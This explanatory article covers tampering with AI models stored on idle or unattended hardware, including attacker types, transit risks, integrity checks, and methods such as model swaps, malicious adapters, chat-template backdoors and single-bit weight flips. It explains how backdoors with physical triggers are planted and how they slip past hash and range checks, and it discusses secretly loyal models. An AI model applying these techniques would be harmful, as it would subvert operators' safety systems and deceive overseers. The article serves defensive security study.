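# Tampering with AI models while their hardware is powered off or unattended

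## What does it mean to tamper with an AI model while its hardware is off or unattended?

A deployed AI model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. Smaller files and programs turn those numbers into a working system. When the machine loses power, the files remain on a drive, a chip or a backup, and someone who reaches them there can copy, alter or destroy them. Security engineers call this an offline attack, which means reading or changing stored data while the system that normally guards it is not running.

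This kind of tampering falls between AI security and embedded security. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reviews the security of models that run on local devices instead of in data centres. According to the review, AI security research has concentrated on attacks through training data and inputs and has paid little attention to the device, while embedded security deals with firmware, keys and communication protocols. Most knowledge about the security of idle machines therefore comes from laptops and phones. This knowledge applies to AI models because a model on a drive is a file like any other, though researchers have seldom tested it on AI systems.

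### A robot in a shed

Suppose a chemical plant owns an inspection robot similar to the *wheeled inspection system* from Edge Impulse, a company that makes AI tools for small devices. One vision model scans the wide view and outputs boxes with confidence scores. When a spot looks interesting, the camera turns towards it and a second model scores the close-up for damage. An ordinary program plans the mission, and a safety layer sits between that program and the motors.

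A technician locks an inspection robot in a shed at six on Friday evening and leaves it unattended for 61 hours, until seven on Monday morning. The padlock looks fine, and the robot starts and drives its usual round. Probably nothing happened. But a visitor on Saturday could have opened the case and copied the drive, or altered one file so that the robot ignores corrosion on any pipe with a certain paint mark. Either way, Monday's round would look normal unless the route included a corroded pipe with that mark.

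Altering the file would make this an evil maid attack, in which someone secretly modifies an unattended device so that it compromises its owner's security the next time it is used. The name comes from a 2009 attack on encrypted laptops in hotel rooms.

### What is on the drive

Weights do not run by themselves. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), which covers the largest public site for sharing models, describes a typical layout in which weights sit beside configuration files, a tokenizer and sometimes custom code. The names inside the weight files are only conventions until code interprets them. A deployed machine may add prompt templates and adapters, and it needs the runtime code that operates the model, the boot code that starts the machine, and cryptographic keys. Changing any of these can alter what the system does, even if every weight stays the same.

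Configuration files hold settings, including where the software should look for the model's parts. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, describe how an attacker can edit one routine entry so that the software fetches a malicious model from somewhere else. Their simple detection rules flagged tens of thousands of the 150,000 repositories they crawled, but 998 of the 1,000 flagged repositories they examined more closely were false alarms.

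The tokenizer is a lookup table that converts text into the numbers a language model works with, and converts the model's output back into text. In an example from NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, an attacker gives "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", so an instruction to deny all unauthorised users reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes an attack on the model's output, in which changing one vocabulary entry turned a harmless command from the model into a destructive one before it reached the machine. A plain object detector has no tokenizer, but it has a list of class names. If an attacker swaps "corroded" and "intact" in that list, even a perfectly accurate detector will label corroded objects as intact and intact objects as corroded.

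A prompt template (or chat template) is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a language model expects, and it often travels in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only this program, adding fewer than ten lines to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the user's message contained a chosen phrase, and showed no measurable loss when it did not. The experiment concerned tampered downloads, but a person holding an unencrypted drive could make the same edit, because it requires only write access to the file.

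An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger base model. Common loading software automatically loads the adapter with the base model, as a contributor to Hugging Face's forum explains in *How to use config files?*. Swapping the adapter leaves the base model unchanged, so a check of the base model alone would not detect the swap.

The remaining items are further from the model but matter at least as much. Runtime code feeds camera images to the model and acts on the results. Oesch and colleagues note that even a correctly working AI chip cannot prevent tampering with data before it reaches the chip or after it leaves. Boot code runs first at power-on and loads everything else, so an attacker who replaces it can influence every program that runs after it. Keys unlock encrypted storage, identify the robot to its operator's network and verify updates. An attacker who replaces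 the key for verifying updates can make the robot accept updates the attacker created.

### Kinds of idleness

An idle period is any time when the hardware holding a model is off, asleep, in transit, in storage or running unattended. Off-time is the length of one power-off period. The idle states differ in what an attacker would find and what obstacles they would face.

| State | Data that persists | Defences that still work |
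|---|---|---|
| Fully off | Everything on the drive; working memory empties | No software runs. Encryption, casing and seals still protect passively; other checks wait for the next start |
| Suspended, memory powered | The drive, plus whatever was in memory, including loaded weights and the key to the drive | No software runs. The casing remains, and perhaps a login screen on waking |
| In transit | As for off or suspended | Packaging, seals and the carrier's records; the site's own locks and cameras no longer help |
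| In storage | Drives, spare units and backups, sometimes for months | The room's locks and cameras; a loose drive has no machine around it to check anything |
| Running unwatched | Everything, in use | Logs, access controls and alarms all work, but nobody may respond in time |

The difference between the first two rows is easy to miss because a suspended machine looks as if it were off. The UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping*, a chapter of the standard that governs power states on ordinary computers, defines sleep as a state in which the processors execute no instructions. In the common form of sleep, only the memory and a few supporting parts stay powered, and the only clock running is the real-time clock that keeps the date. Robots with other kinds of boards follow their own schemes, but they too must keep memory powered to wake quickly.

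Keeping memory powered during sleep makes a machine less secure. Windows machines sleep by default when idle, and a user who wakes one need not enter the drive's PIN again, according to *BitLocker countermeasures*, Microsoft's current guidance on disk encryption. Against a skilled attacker with plenty of time, Microsoft advises owners to disable sleep and to shut down or hibernate the device before it leaves an authorised person's control. Hibernation copies the contents of memory to a file on the drive and then cuts nearly all power, according to Microsoft's *System power states*, so the drive locks again. Relocking the drive doesn't help if the machine unlocks it automatically at startup, without a PIN, as a robot that has to restart by itself usually does.

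Many robots normally run unwatched. The commercial inspection robot in ANYbotics' *Meet ANYmal* walks for about 90 minutes on a battery and returns to a docking station on its own, where a full charge takes three hours. If it always charges fully, it spends two thirds of its working life at a dock, switched on and possibly unattended.

### How an idle period differs from a live attack

Microsoft's older guidance for Windows 8.1, *BitLocker Countermeasures*, states, "No operating system can protect a device when the operating system is offline." An intruder on a running system has to get past access rules and avoid monitoring software, and may leave entries in a log, but when the power is off, no program is running to write the log.

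If somebody plugs in or removes a card while a computer sleeps, the unpowered slot generates no event, so the UEFI Forum's power standard requires the operating system to search for added or removed devices when it wakes. This search can show that a part is missing or new, but not when the change happened. It finds nothing if somebody took out a drive, copied it and put the same drive back.

An offline attacker also has freer access to the files. A running operating system enforces file permissions, but it can't enforce them on a drive attached to another computer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on phones, covers TYPHON, an attack on running apps that required building a writable counterpart of the model because mobile AI software treats the original as read-only. An offline attacker with an unencrypted drive can skip that step. The attacker also doesn't have to hurry, and can copy the drive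 on Friday night, test an altered model at home on Saturday and install it on Sunday.

The timing of events is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Many small boards have no battery to keep a clock running, so they restart with the wrong date. If the clock did keep running, someone with access to the board may be able to reset it. File dates are little help, because they are stored on the same drive as the files and an attacker can rewrite them too.

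An attacker also loses some options when the machine is fully off, because it has no keys in memory and performs no computation whose power consumption or radio emissions could leak the weights. To exploit either, the attacker has to switch the machine on, which restarts any defences that start with it.

### Copying, changing and disabling

Three harms can follow, and they call for different defences. Copying takes away the model's secrecy. It leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the files will not reveal it. The model is often easy to find. *SoK* describes researchers who located models inside iPhone apps by their characteristic file extensions. An attacker who has the weights can develop deceptive inputs in private, and Oesch and colleagues stress that such inputs tend to work on other models built for the same task. If the plant has forty robots with the same model, copying it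 from one unattended robot exposes them all. The operator can cut the stolen copy off from future updates, but cannot get the weights back.

Changing the model attacks its integrity. Evidence from phones suggests that attackers can usefully alter even a finished, compiled model. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an attack called DeepPayload, which inserted hidden behaviour into models already compiled for release, without the training data or any retraining. It compromised 54 of 116 real Android apps. The researchers worked on app files, where the models were also at rest.

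Making the model unusable is the crudest harm and usually the quickest to be noticed. A robot fails to start, for example, and its operator installs a reference copy, meaning a copy of the model kept where the attacker could not have reached it. A subtler attack exploits the owner's defences. Some hardware is tamper-responsive, which means it reacts immediately to interference, for example by erasing keys. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger this reaction deliberately may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. False alarms do similar damage without an attacker, because a healthy machine can't be used while it is quarantined.

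### Hashes, signatures, keys and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. To check the robot on Monday, the technician computes the hash of each stored file and compares it with a value recorded earlier. The recorded value must be kept somewhere the visitor could not reach, because anyone who can replace the model can also replace a hash stored next to it. A match means that the file has the same bits as before, but a mismatch does not prove that the model behaves differently. Oesch and colleagues describe how, in certain networks, one can reorder and rescale the neurons in one layer and undo both steps in the next. This changes the weights, and therefore the hash, but the network still computes the same function.

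A digital signature also lets people check who approved the file. The developer computes a value from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this developer approved exactly these bits. The signature does not show that the file is harmless, since a developer can sign a model that already contains a backdoor. It also does not show that the file is current. In a rollback, an attacker puts back an older model, flaws included, and its signature is still valid.

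An encryption key is the secret value that makes encrypted data readable. Someone who copies an encrypted drive can't read it without the key. But the robot also needs the key to start, so the key must either be stored inside the robot or supplied from outside at each start. Much of the protection depends on which of these methods is used.

An attacker may also have altered whatever performs these checks. Microsoft says in the older guidance that compromised software might be unable to detect the compromise. The checks therefore have to start from a root of trust, the small piece of hardware or fixed code whose correctness every later check depends on. On many computers, a security chip called the TPM (Trusted Platform Module) helps by storing keys, recording what software the machine started and signing reports about that software.

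In remote attestation, the device sends a distant verifier a signed report of what software it started, and the verifier can withhold the model or its decryption key until the report is satisfactory. Oesch and colleagues note that the report is only a snapshot, that it does not prove the robot later used the model it measured, and that a measurement of the main processor leaves out an attached AI chip. Attestation also requires the robot to be on and connected, so a robot sends no report if it is switched off, has lost its network connection or lies open on somebody's bench. Their list of open research questions includes what a device should be allowed to do while nobody can verify it.

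## Who could reach an idle model, and where?

A padlocked shed keeps out passers-by, but not the technician who holds the key, the contractor who services the battery or the cleaner, whose access to the AI model is often overlooked. Most people who can easily reach an idle machine have an ordinary reason to be near it and wouldn't know what to do with a file of weights. Those who would know usually have to break in, wait for the machine to be moved or pay someone who already has access.

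In its report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) treats any physical contact with a machine as serious, arguing that physical access usually leads to the sensitive information on it. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because an evil maid attack can capture the password when the owner returns. The tools can be as cheap as a $180 USB cable with a concealed chip that gives remote control of a computer. Almost 12% of the more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies have made public involved some physical element, although the underlying records may define "physical" differently from RAND.

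### People with a reason to be there

A device's user has the easiest access, because they have the machine for years with no guard or deadline. The user may want to remove a restriction, avoid a licence fee, copy the model for a competing product or make a monitoring device report better numbers. Researchers had much the same access in the phone experiments described earlier, in which they found models inside apps and altered them. A company that leases robots therefore has to count its customers among the possible attackers.

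A cleaner has minutes or a few hours, often at night and often every week, and needs little skill if someone else supplies the tool. RAND lists a case at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London in which attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record typing, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A repair technician has tools, permission to open the machine and an innocent explanation for any part that looks disturbed. RAND also cites news reports about Stuxnet, the sabotage operation against Iran's nuclear programme. The operation reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant, where the mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device. Neither case involved an AI model, but Stuxnet is the closer precedent for altering one because it aimed to change how equipment behaved.

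The Natanz account also suggests that the person who enters the room can be a poor guide to the threat. RAND notes that capable adversaries can anonymously hire local criminals to enter an easily accessible location, with almost no risk to themselves. An operator who learns that only the cleaner had access over the weekend knows who had the opportunity, but not how skilled an adversary may have been behind the visit.

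A data-centre insider has a badge and knows the layout. The motive may be money, resentment or outside pressure, and RAND's list of routes to the weights includes bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired. The 32 experts RAND interviewed gave widely varying answers about physical attacks but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Servers in a data centre seldom stand idle, so an insider's easiest targets may be backups, spare drives and failed disks awaiting disposal. An insider might also find forgotten checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. RAND found several companies that had disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them.

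### Thieves, criminal groups and armies

An ordinary thief wants the hardware and may never learn that it holds a model, but still takes the data with it. RAND cites a laptop containing personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel, which was stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The thief has unlimited time with the machine, but the owner knows it is gone and can cancel its keys and accounts. A stolen robot that turns up two weeks later is harder to deal with, because somebody may have changed it in the meantime.

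Criminal groups plan their break-ins and sometimes use force. In Chicago, attackers broke into a data facility, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. The value of the haul suggests that they wanted servers to sell. A group that realized it had taken a model could also demand a ransom for it or offer it to a competitor.

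Larger models take an intruder longer to copy. At 500 megabytes per second, reading a terabyte from a drive takes about 33 minutes. That is the scale of storage RAND assumes for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A 100-megabyte vision model takes a fifth of a second. An intruder with ten minutes could copy the small model and leave everything in place, but would have to carry off the drives to steal a frontier model, which the owner would notice. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to monitor or prevent, but the owner of an inspection robot with a small model does not have that advantage.

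An army that captures equipment, such as a data centre or a drone, can keep it indefinitely and hand it to a state laboratory. The army may want to learn what the enemy's model can recognise, find inputs that deceive it, or use the system itself. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. RAND cites this as an example of a military takeover, but the example doesn't involve an AI model.

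### RAND's five categories

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources and capabilities behind an operation. Attackers in each category can do everything those in lower categories can. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories. For example, a system at SL3 should be able to stop attackers up to OC3. The table pairs the categories with some of the physical measures each level adds.

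| Category and level | Attackers | Physical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data centre |
| OC2, SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, a visitor log, and storage of weights only on servers |
| OC3, SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Frequent searches for intruders and routine searches for unauthorised devices |
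| OC4, SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year | A log of all access and a ban on devices near the hardware |
| OC5, SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters and rigorous inspection of devices |

The security levels don't address insiders until SL3, so a company could fully meet SL2 and still have no defence designed to stop its own night-shift staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

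RAND wrote the scale for the theft of frontier models and left out attacks on a model's integrity, so it needs care when applied to an idle robot. RAND also expects an SL2 organisation to keep weights on servers and off local devices, which rules out any robot, phone or camera that carries its own model. The attacker categories still apply to such devices, because a criminal syndicate has much the same resources whether it targets a server or an idle robot. The security levels apply less well, but an operator can borrow single measures from them, such as the SL3 practice of frequently comparing a system with a known good configuration.

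### Three tiers for hardware already in the attacker's hands

RAND's scale covers the whole effort of gaining access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) begins with an adversary who already has the device. It covers chips that would enforce rules on their owners, for example by limiting how much computation they perform without a licence, so the expected attacker is often the owner.

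The first tier consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the device's logic, by modifying weakly protected firmware or exploiting mistakes in the licence check. Existing techniques, such as signed firmware and a boot process that starts from a root of trust, can in principle stop them.

The second tier consists of well-resourced groups outside government, working in countries that tolerate them. They can physically attack selected chips with equipment that anyone can buy. One method is to measure a chip's power use or radio emissions while it handles a secret key. Another is to disturb the chip's voltage while it checks a licence, so that the check malfunctions.

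Nation states form the third tier. Their laboratories can open a chip, place probes on its circuits and edit the circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers such work too slow and expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. A state would do more damage by compromising the chip's design or the factory, which would put the same flaw into an entire production run.

Ansari concludes that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two tiers and leaves evidence that inspectors can find when a state is responsible. This reasoning applies only partly to stored models. Evading limits on thousands of chips requires defeating the protection on each one, but a thief needs to extract a model only once, so even a laborious attack on one of the plant's forty robots may be worth the effort. The argument holds up better for tampering, since an attacker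 who wants to alter all forty robots has to reach each one or find the backup or update server that supplies them.

Even expensive AI hardware can be poorly protected against physical attack. Ansari cites a separate RAND report, which found that the security features on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, protect cloud customers who share a machine but do not protect the chip itself from physical attack. NVIDIA did not design them to stop a technician or insider who has the server open on a bench.

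### The billion-dollar attacker

The most demanding published threat model comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach that level. The task force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The threat model covers tampering and disruption as well as theft.

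RAND warns against treating a billion dollars, the budget at the top of the scale, as the value a model must have to be worth attacking, because a state that has already paid for its tools and teams can use them again at a much lower cost. Less valuable models may therefore face some of the same people and equipment.

Thiergart and colleagues set rules to counter this attacker in the secure areas that hold the hardware. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, must be escorted continuously and have their actions logged. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people because, according to the draft, private companies cannot vet their staff well enough to rely on any one person against a sophisticated adversary. Two people can still conspire,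 and the underlying US government guidance suggests rotating the duty to make that harder.

The draft also limits how long an intruder can work undisturbed. Motion sensors cover the secure area, and guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is in approved containers, or within 5 minutes if it is in the open. At the drive speed used above, an intruder could copy 450 gigabytes in 15 minutes. That is also ample time to change a small file, so a fast response protects a large model from copying better than it protects any model from alteration.

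The rule on moving weights makes them harder to steal over a network, but it also creates regular periods when they are idle. Thiergart and colleagues confine the weights to isolated networks, each inside a single building, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to get out, even if every other defence had failed. The same limit applies to legitimate transfers, so any that are too large for it must travel on encrypted physical media with suitable physical safeguards. One possible arrangement in the draft for training across several sites would move media between buildings every day, leaving the weights on an unpowered drive in a vehicle during each trip.

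### Interception in transit

In one known case, a developer physically transported the weights of a frontier model. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases accompanied by armed security. OpenAI probably delivered them by hand because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. Nobody has reported any interference with the briefcases. The security gives some idea of the care a developer takes when the customer is a nuclear weapons laboratory.

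Most AI hardware is shipped with fewer precautions. In August 2025, Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources for that case, who work in the server supply chain, did not know who had installed the trackers or at what point on the route. Dell told Reuters it knew of no such government initiative.

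If the account is right, someone opened AI servers on their way from the factory to the buyer and hid trackers inside. No model was involved, and new servers may not contain one. But a person with time to hide a tracker in a server probably also has time to remove a drive or connect something to it. Some of the trackers were found. Two resellers of export-controlled chips in China said they regularly inspected servers for them, and a US court filing quotes one alleged smuggler telling another to look carefully. These buyers had a strong reason to search, but an operator getting a robot back from repair may not.

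In a better-documented case from 1985, the US Customs Service, acting on a search warrant, intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and installed a tracker, according to a court decision reviewed by Reuters. Unlike most possible attackers, customs services can lawfully open a sealed package, so a broken seal on arrival may only mean that the package had a routine inspection. Reuters's sources say that US agents sometimes install trackers with the shipper's consent and sometimes without its knowledge.

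Devices that travel with their users are exposed in the same way. RAND describes how US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory returning from Chile, and pressured him into letting them search his NASA phone. It also cites news reports about the suspected copying of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, during a trip to China in late 2007. According to RAND, capable actors have the infrastructure to reach devices left in hotel rooms. Neither traveller is known to have carried a model, but an engineer who flies to a customer with one on a laptop faces the same risks.

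Couriers are harder to classify. They hold sealed packages for hours or days and need no pretext to be near them, so a bribed courier could lend a package overnight to someone with the right tools. The tracker reports are consistent with help from a carrier but do not establish it. For returning equipment, Thiergart and colleagues include US government guidance on inspecting parts that have left an organisation's control. The guidance lists changed packaging and travel to high-risk places as reasons to inspect.

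### Which pairings have happened?

The motives, times and skills in the next table are estimates based on each setting. The last column rests on the cases above.

| Attacker and setting | Likely motive | Time with the hardware | Skill and tools | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device's own user, at home or on site | Remove limits, avoid fees, copy the model | Years | Varies widely; an ordinary computer may be enough | Documented with real models, by researchers |
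| Thief, almost anywhere | Sell the hardware | Unlimited after the theft | Low | Documented for a laptop; plausible for models |
| Cleaner or repair technician, in an office, plant or shed | Payment or pressure from someone else | Minutes to hours, often repeatedly | Low for a cleaner with supplied tools; higher for a technician | Documented for other computers; plausible for models |
| Data-centre insider, near backups and spare drives | Money, resentment, coercion | Minutes to hours on any shift | Good knowledge of the site | Plausible; experts rate insiders a major risk |
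| Courier or customs service, in transit | A bribe, law enforcement or espionage | Hours to days | Low for a courier; legal powers and trained staff for customs | Documented for customs, without a model; plausible for couriers |
| Criminal group, at a data centre or store | Resale, ransom, industrial espionage | Minutes on site, unlimited afterwards | Moderate to high; sometimes force | Documented for servers; plausible for models |
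| Army, with captured equipment | Intelligence, reuse, finding weaknesses | Unlimited | State laboratories | Documented for data centres; plausible for models |
| Intelligence service, at a hotel, border or data centre | Steal frontier weights or plant hidden behaviour | Minutes to days | The best available | Reported for copying a laptop; speculative for altering stored weights |

Only the first row has firm evidence that anyone reached and changed a stored AI model, and those people were researchers. In most of the other rows, people gained the access described, but no AI model was involved. This matters less for theft than for tampering, because a thief who takes a server takes whatever is on it. An attacker who alters a model has to understand the system, make a change that survives ordinary use and avoid leaving traces, and none of the burglars, soldiers or border officers in these cases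 attempted that.

The evidence is weakest for the most capable attackers, intelligence services. None of the cases above involves one changing a model's weights during an idle period. Such an attack is speculative on the public record, but that record is a poor guide to its probability. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a successful alteration would be among the hardest to discover. A frontier developer therefore has reason to plan for one, starting with insiders and with drives that leave the building. At the plant with the inspection robot, the customer, the contractor and the thief are more likely attackers, and any of them would need only a few minutes alone in the shed.

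## What can an attacker change in a stored model?

A visitor alone with the robot can replace its model, add a small file that adjusts it, rewrite some of its weights, or change only the settings around them. RAND's *Model Manipulation*, a short reference entry on this threat, covers all of these because its definition includes the model's architecture, its configuration and the environment it runs in. RAND rates the difficulty as moderate and the consequences as high. It says such attacks have become easier because public collections of models have grown and users often cannot verify where a model came from. The routes it lists include compromised suppliers, insiders and stolen credentials, but not opening a machine that is switched off, which can also let an attacker write to the files.

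### Sabotage and subversion

In the essay *Why Securing AI Model Weights Isn't Enough*, Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Scrambling the robot's corrosion detector would be sabotage, while training it to ignore any pipe with a certain paint mark would be subversion. A visitor who subverts the detector may want it to work perfectly on every other pipe so that nobody looks more closely.

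Sabotage is usually easier to notice, because a worse model tends to score lower on tests. Banerjee adds that some changes could harm a model's real work without lowering its test scores, and that a lower score may not reveal the cause. Sabotage can also waste power. Phone chips save energy by skipping zeros in a model's calculations, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes an attack that reduces the number of zeros. It increased battery consumption by 14 to 21% without making the model less accurate, and an operator might well blame the increase on an old battery.

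Banerjee divides subversion into systematic bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. A biased model favours one side whenever a particular subject comes up. A model with a secret loyalty would work towards the attacker's goals in many situations, without any trigger. Banerjee considers secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat and expects models to become capable of them soon. The published experiments on editing weights produce backdoors and biases, which are much simpler than secret loyalties.

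An attacker who adds a backdoor to a model has to decide how often it should activate. A common trigger affects more decisions than a rare one but is more likely to come up in testing. The choice is easier for an attacker who can visit the site where the model is used, because they can choose a rare trigger and place it where they need it. If the model controls a robot that inspects pipes, for example, they can paint the trigger mark on any pipe the robot should ignore.

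Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of frontier models. They consider criminals less likely because stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better than tampering. At the plant, however, a contractor who has skipped repairs has an obvious reason to want a detector that overlooks corrosion.

The table lists the possible changes, from replacing everything to leaving the weights alone. All of them require write access to the files.

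| Change | What else the attacker needs | Effect on the files |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole model | A replacement that accepts the same inputs and gives the same form of output | Replaces the weight file |
| Add or swap an adapter | The base model, training examples and a short training run | Adds or replaces a small file; the base model stays the same |
| Edit selected weights | A copy of the model and a way to find the weights that matter | Alters part of the weight file |
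| Flip single bits | A copy of the model and a more careful search | Alters as little as one bit |
| Change the template or configuration | Knowledge of the software, but little of the model | Alters a few lines, sometimes inside the weight file |
| Change the computation graph | Tools that can read the compiled model | Adds or redirects operations; the weights can stay the same |

### Swapping the whole model

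Swapping the stored model for one the attacker trained elsewhere gives the attacker the most control. Banerjee singles out this attack because the machine then runs a model the developer did not train, which bypasses every safeguard on the developer's training data. A swap is also more predictable than planting bad examples on public websites and hoping that a developer collects them. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker who plants examples can't control whether they survive filtering or have the intended effect.

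The replacement must accept the same images, return boxes in the same format and find corrosion about as well as the original. Training such a model from scratch would take thousands of labelled pictures of pipes. An attacker who copied the original on an earlier visit needs far fewer, because the copy already detects corrosion and further training can add one exception. Doing this to a frontier model takes much more skill and computing power.

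A hash comparison will reveal changes to the weights that ordinary use may not. Banerjee recommends keeping signed records of how a model was trained and regularly checking the deployed weights against a reference hash. Further training is a less reliable remedy for a suspect model. Banerjee cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then wrote insecure code. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

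### Adding an adapter

An adapter is a file of extra weights, much smaller than the model itself, that can change the model's behaviour. In LoRA, the most common design, these weights form pairs of narrow matrices. The software multiplies each pair and adds the result to one of the base model's large matrices, so a few million numbers can adjust billions.

In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter of this kind as a comparison for their own attack. It was meant to make Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi. The adapter had 2,293,760 weights, less than a tenth of one percent of the model's total, and training took 300 pairs of examples and 375 steps. The model's opinion shifted by more than a set threshold in 89.6% of test cases.

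An attacker needs some machine-learning skill to tamper with a model through an adapter, but no unusual equipment. The most visible trace is a new file, or a changed file if the machine already used an adapter. The attacker can also merge the adapter into the base model. This leaves no extra file but changes the weights, so an integrity check of the base model would fail.

### Editing selected weights

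The crudest edits set many weights to zero or add random noise to them. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights below data poisoning because such edits are easy to spot. A block of zeros is conspicuous, and noise raises the model's error well above the values the developer recorded during training. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip these comparisons. The owner of an inspection robot probably never had the training records and can judge the model only by its ordinary performance.

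An attacker can change a single fact in a model and leave its other answers much as they were. In 2023 Mithril Security did this to the open language model GPT-J-6B. The company used a published editing technique to produce a version, called PoisonGPT, that named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. PoisonGPT was meant to demonstrate a risk of downloaded models, but the same technique would work on any copy whose weights the attacker can read and write.

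Since then, researchers have found much smaller changes that have larger effects. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) changed only the signs of weights. Two sign changes cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by 99.8%. One or two ruined several object detectors, which are closer to what the inspection robot runs. Two also cut the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to zero.

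The method needs no training data or lengthy search. One of its examples targets the small filters that find edges by comparing neighbouring pixels. An early layer of an image model often contains such filters. Reversing the sign of one large weight is enough to spoil the comparison, and every later layer then works from the damaged result.

### How one bit can matter

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and its importance depends on its position in a number. In one common 16-bit format, the first bit gives the sign, the next five give an exponent and the last ten give a fraction:

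value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) illustrates this with a weight of 0.5, which has an exponent of 14 and a fraction of zero. Changing the last bit makes the weight about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Changing the sign bit makes it −0.5. Changing the highest bit of the exponent raises the exponent from 14 to 30 and the weight to 32,768.

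A weight that large may crash the program, and anyone who checks the range of values can spot it. Guo and colleagues therefore considered only changes that kept the weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. They ranked candidates by how strongly the model's error depended on each weight and by how much changing one bit could alter that weight. They had full access to the models, and searching a large one took tens of minutes.

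Changing one bit reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 68% to 0%. The search found 52 bits that could each push the model's score below 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the attack could change only 8-bit weights, it succeeded in 11 of 14 cases, and some cases required changing several bits. The evaluations used 100 questions and kept the best outcome of three runs, so they show what a determined attacker could achieve.

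A model that guessed would get about a quarter of the answers right, so the altered model, which scored zero, had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. A user would notice the damage at the first question, even though the changed weight looks similar to the weights around it.

Random changes usually do far less damage. In *Rotated Robustness* (2026), researchers flipped about three in every ten thousand eligible bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, in each of 500 trials. The model's predictions stayed close to normal in most trials but became catastrophically worse in 26. Blind changes, such as those an attacker might make to encrypted weights, are therefore an unreliable form of sabotage, but they can still do serious damage.

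### From breaking a model to steering it

Later attacks are designed to do less obvious damage. *TFL* (2026), which presents a method for making a model produce chosen outputs, describes an earlier attack called SilentStriker that makes a language model give wrong answers in fluent, natural prose, so a test of writing quality would not catch it. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) compares how single-bit changes affect a model across many inputs and finds that the drop in accuracy does not fully describe the effect.

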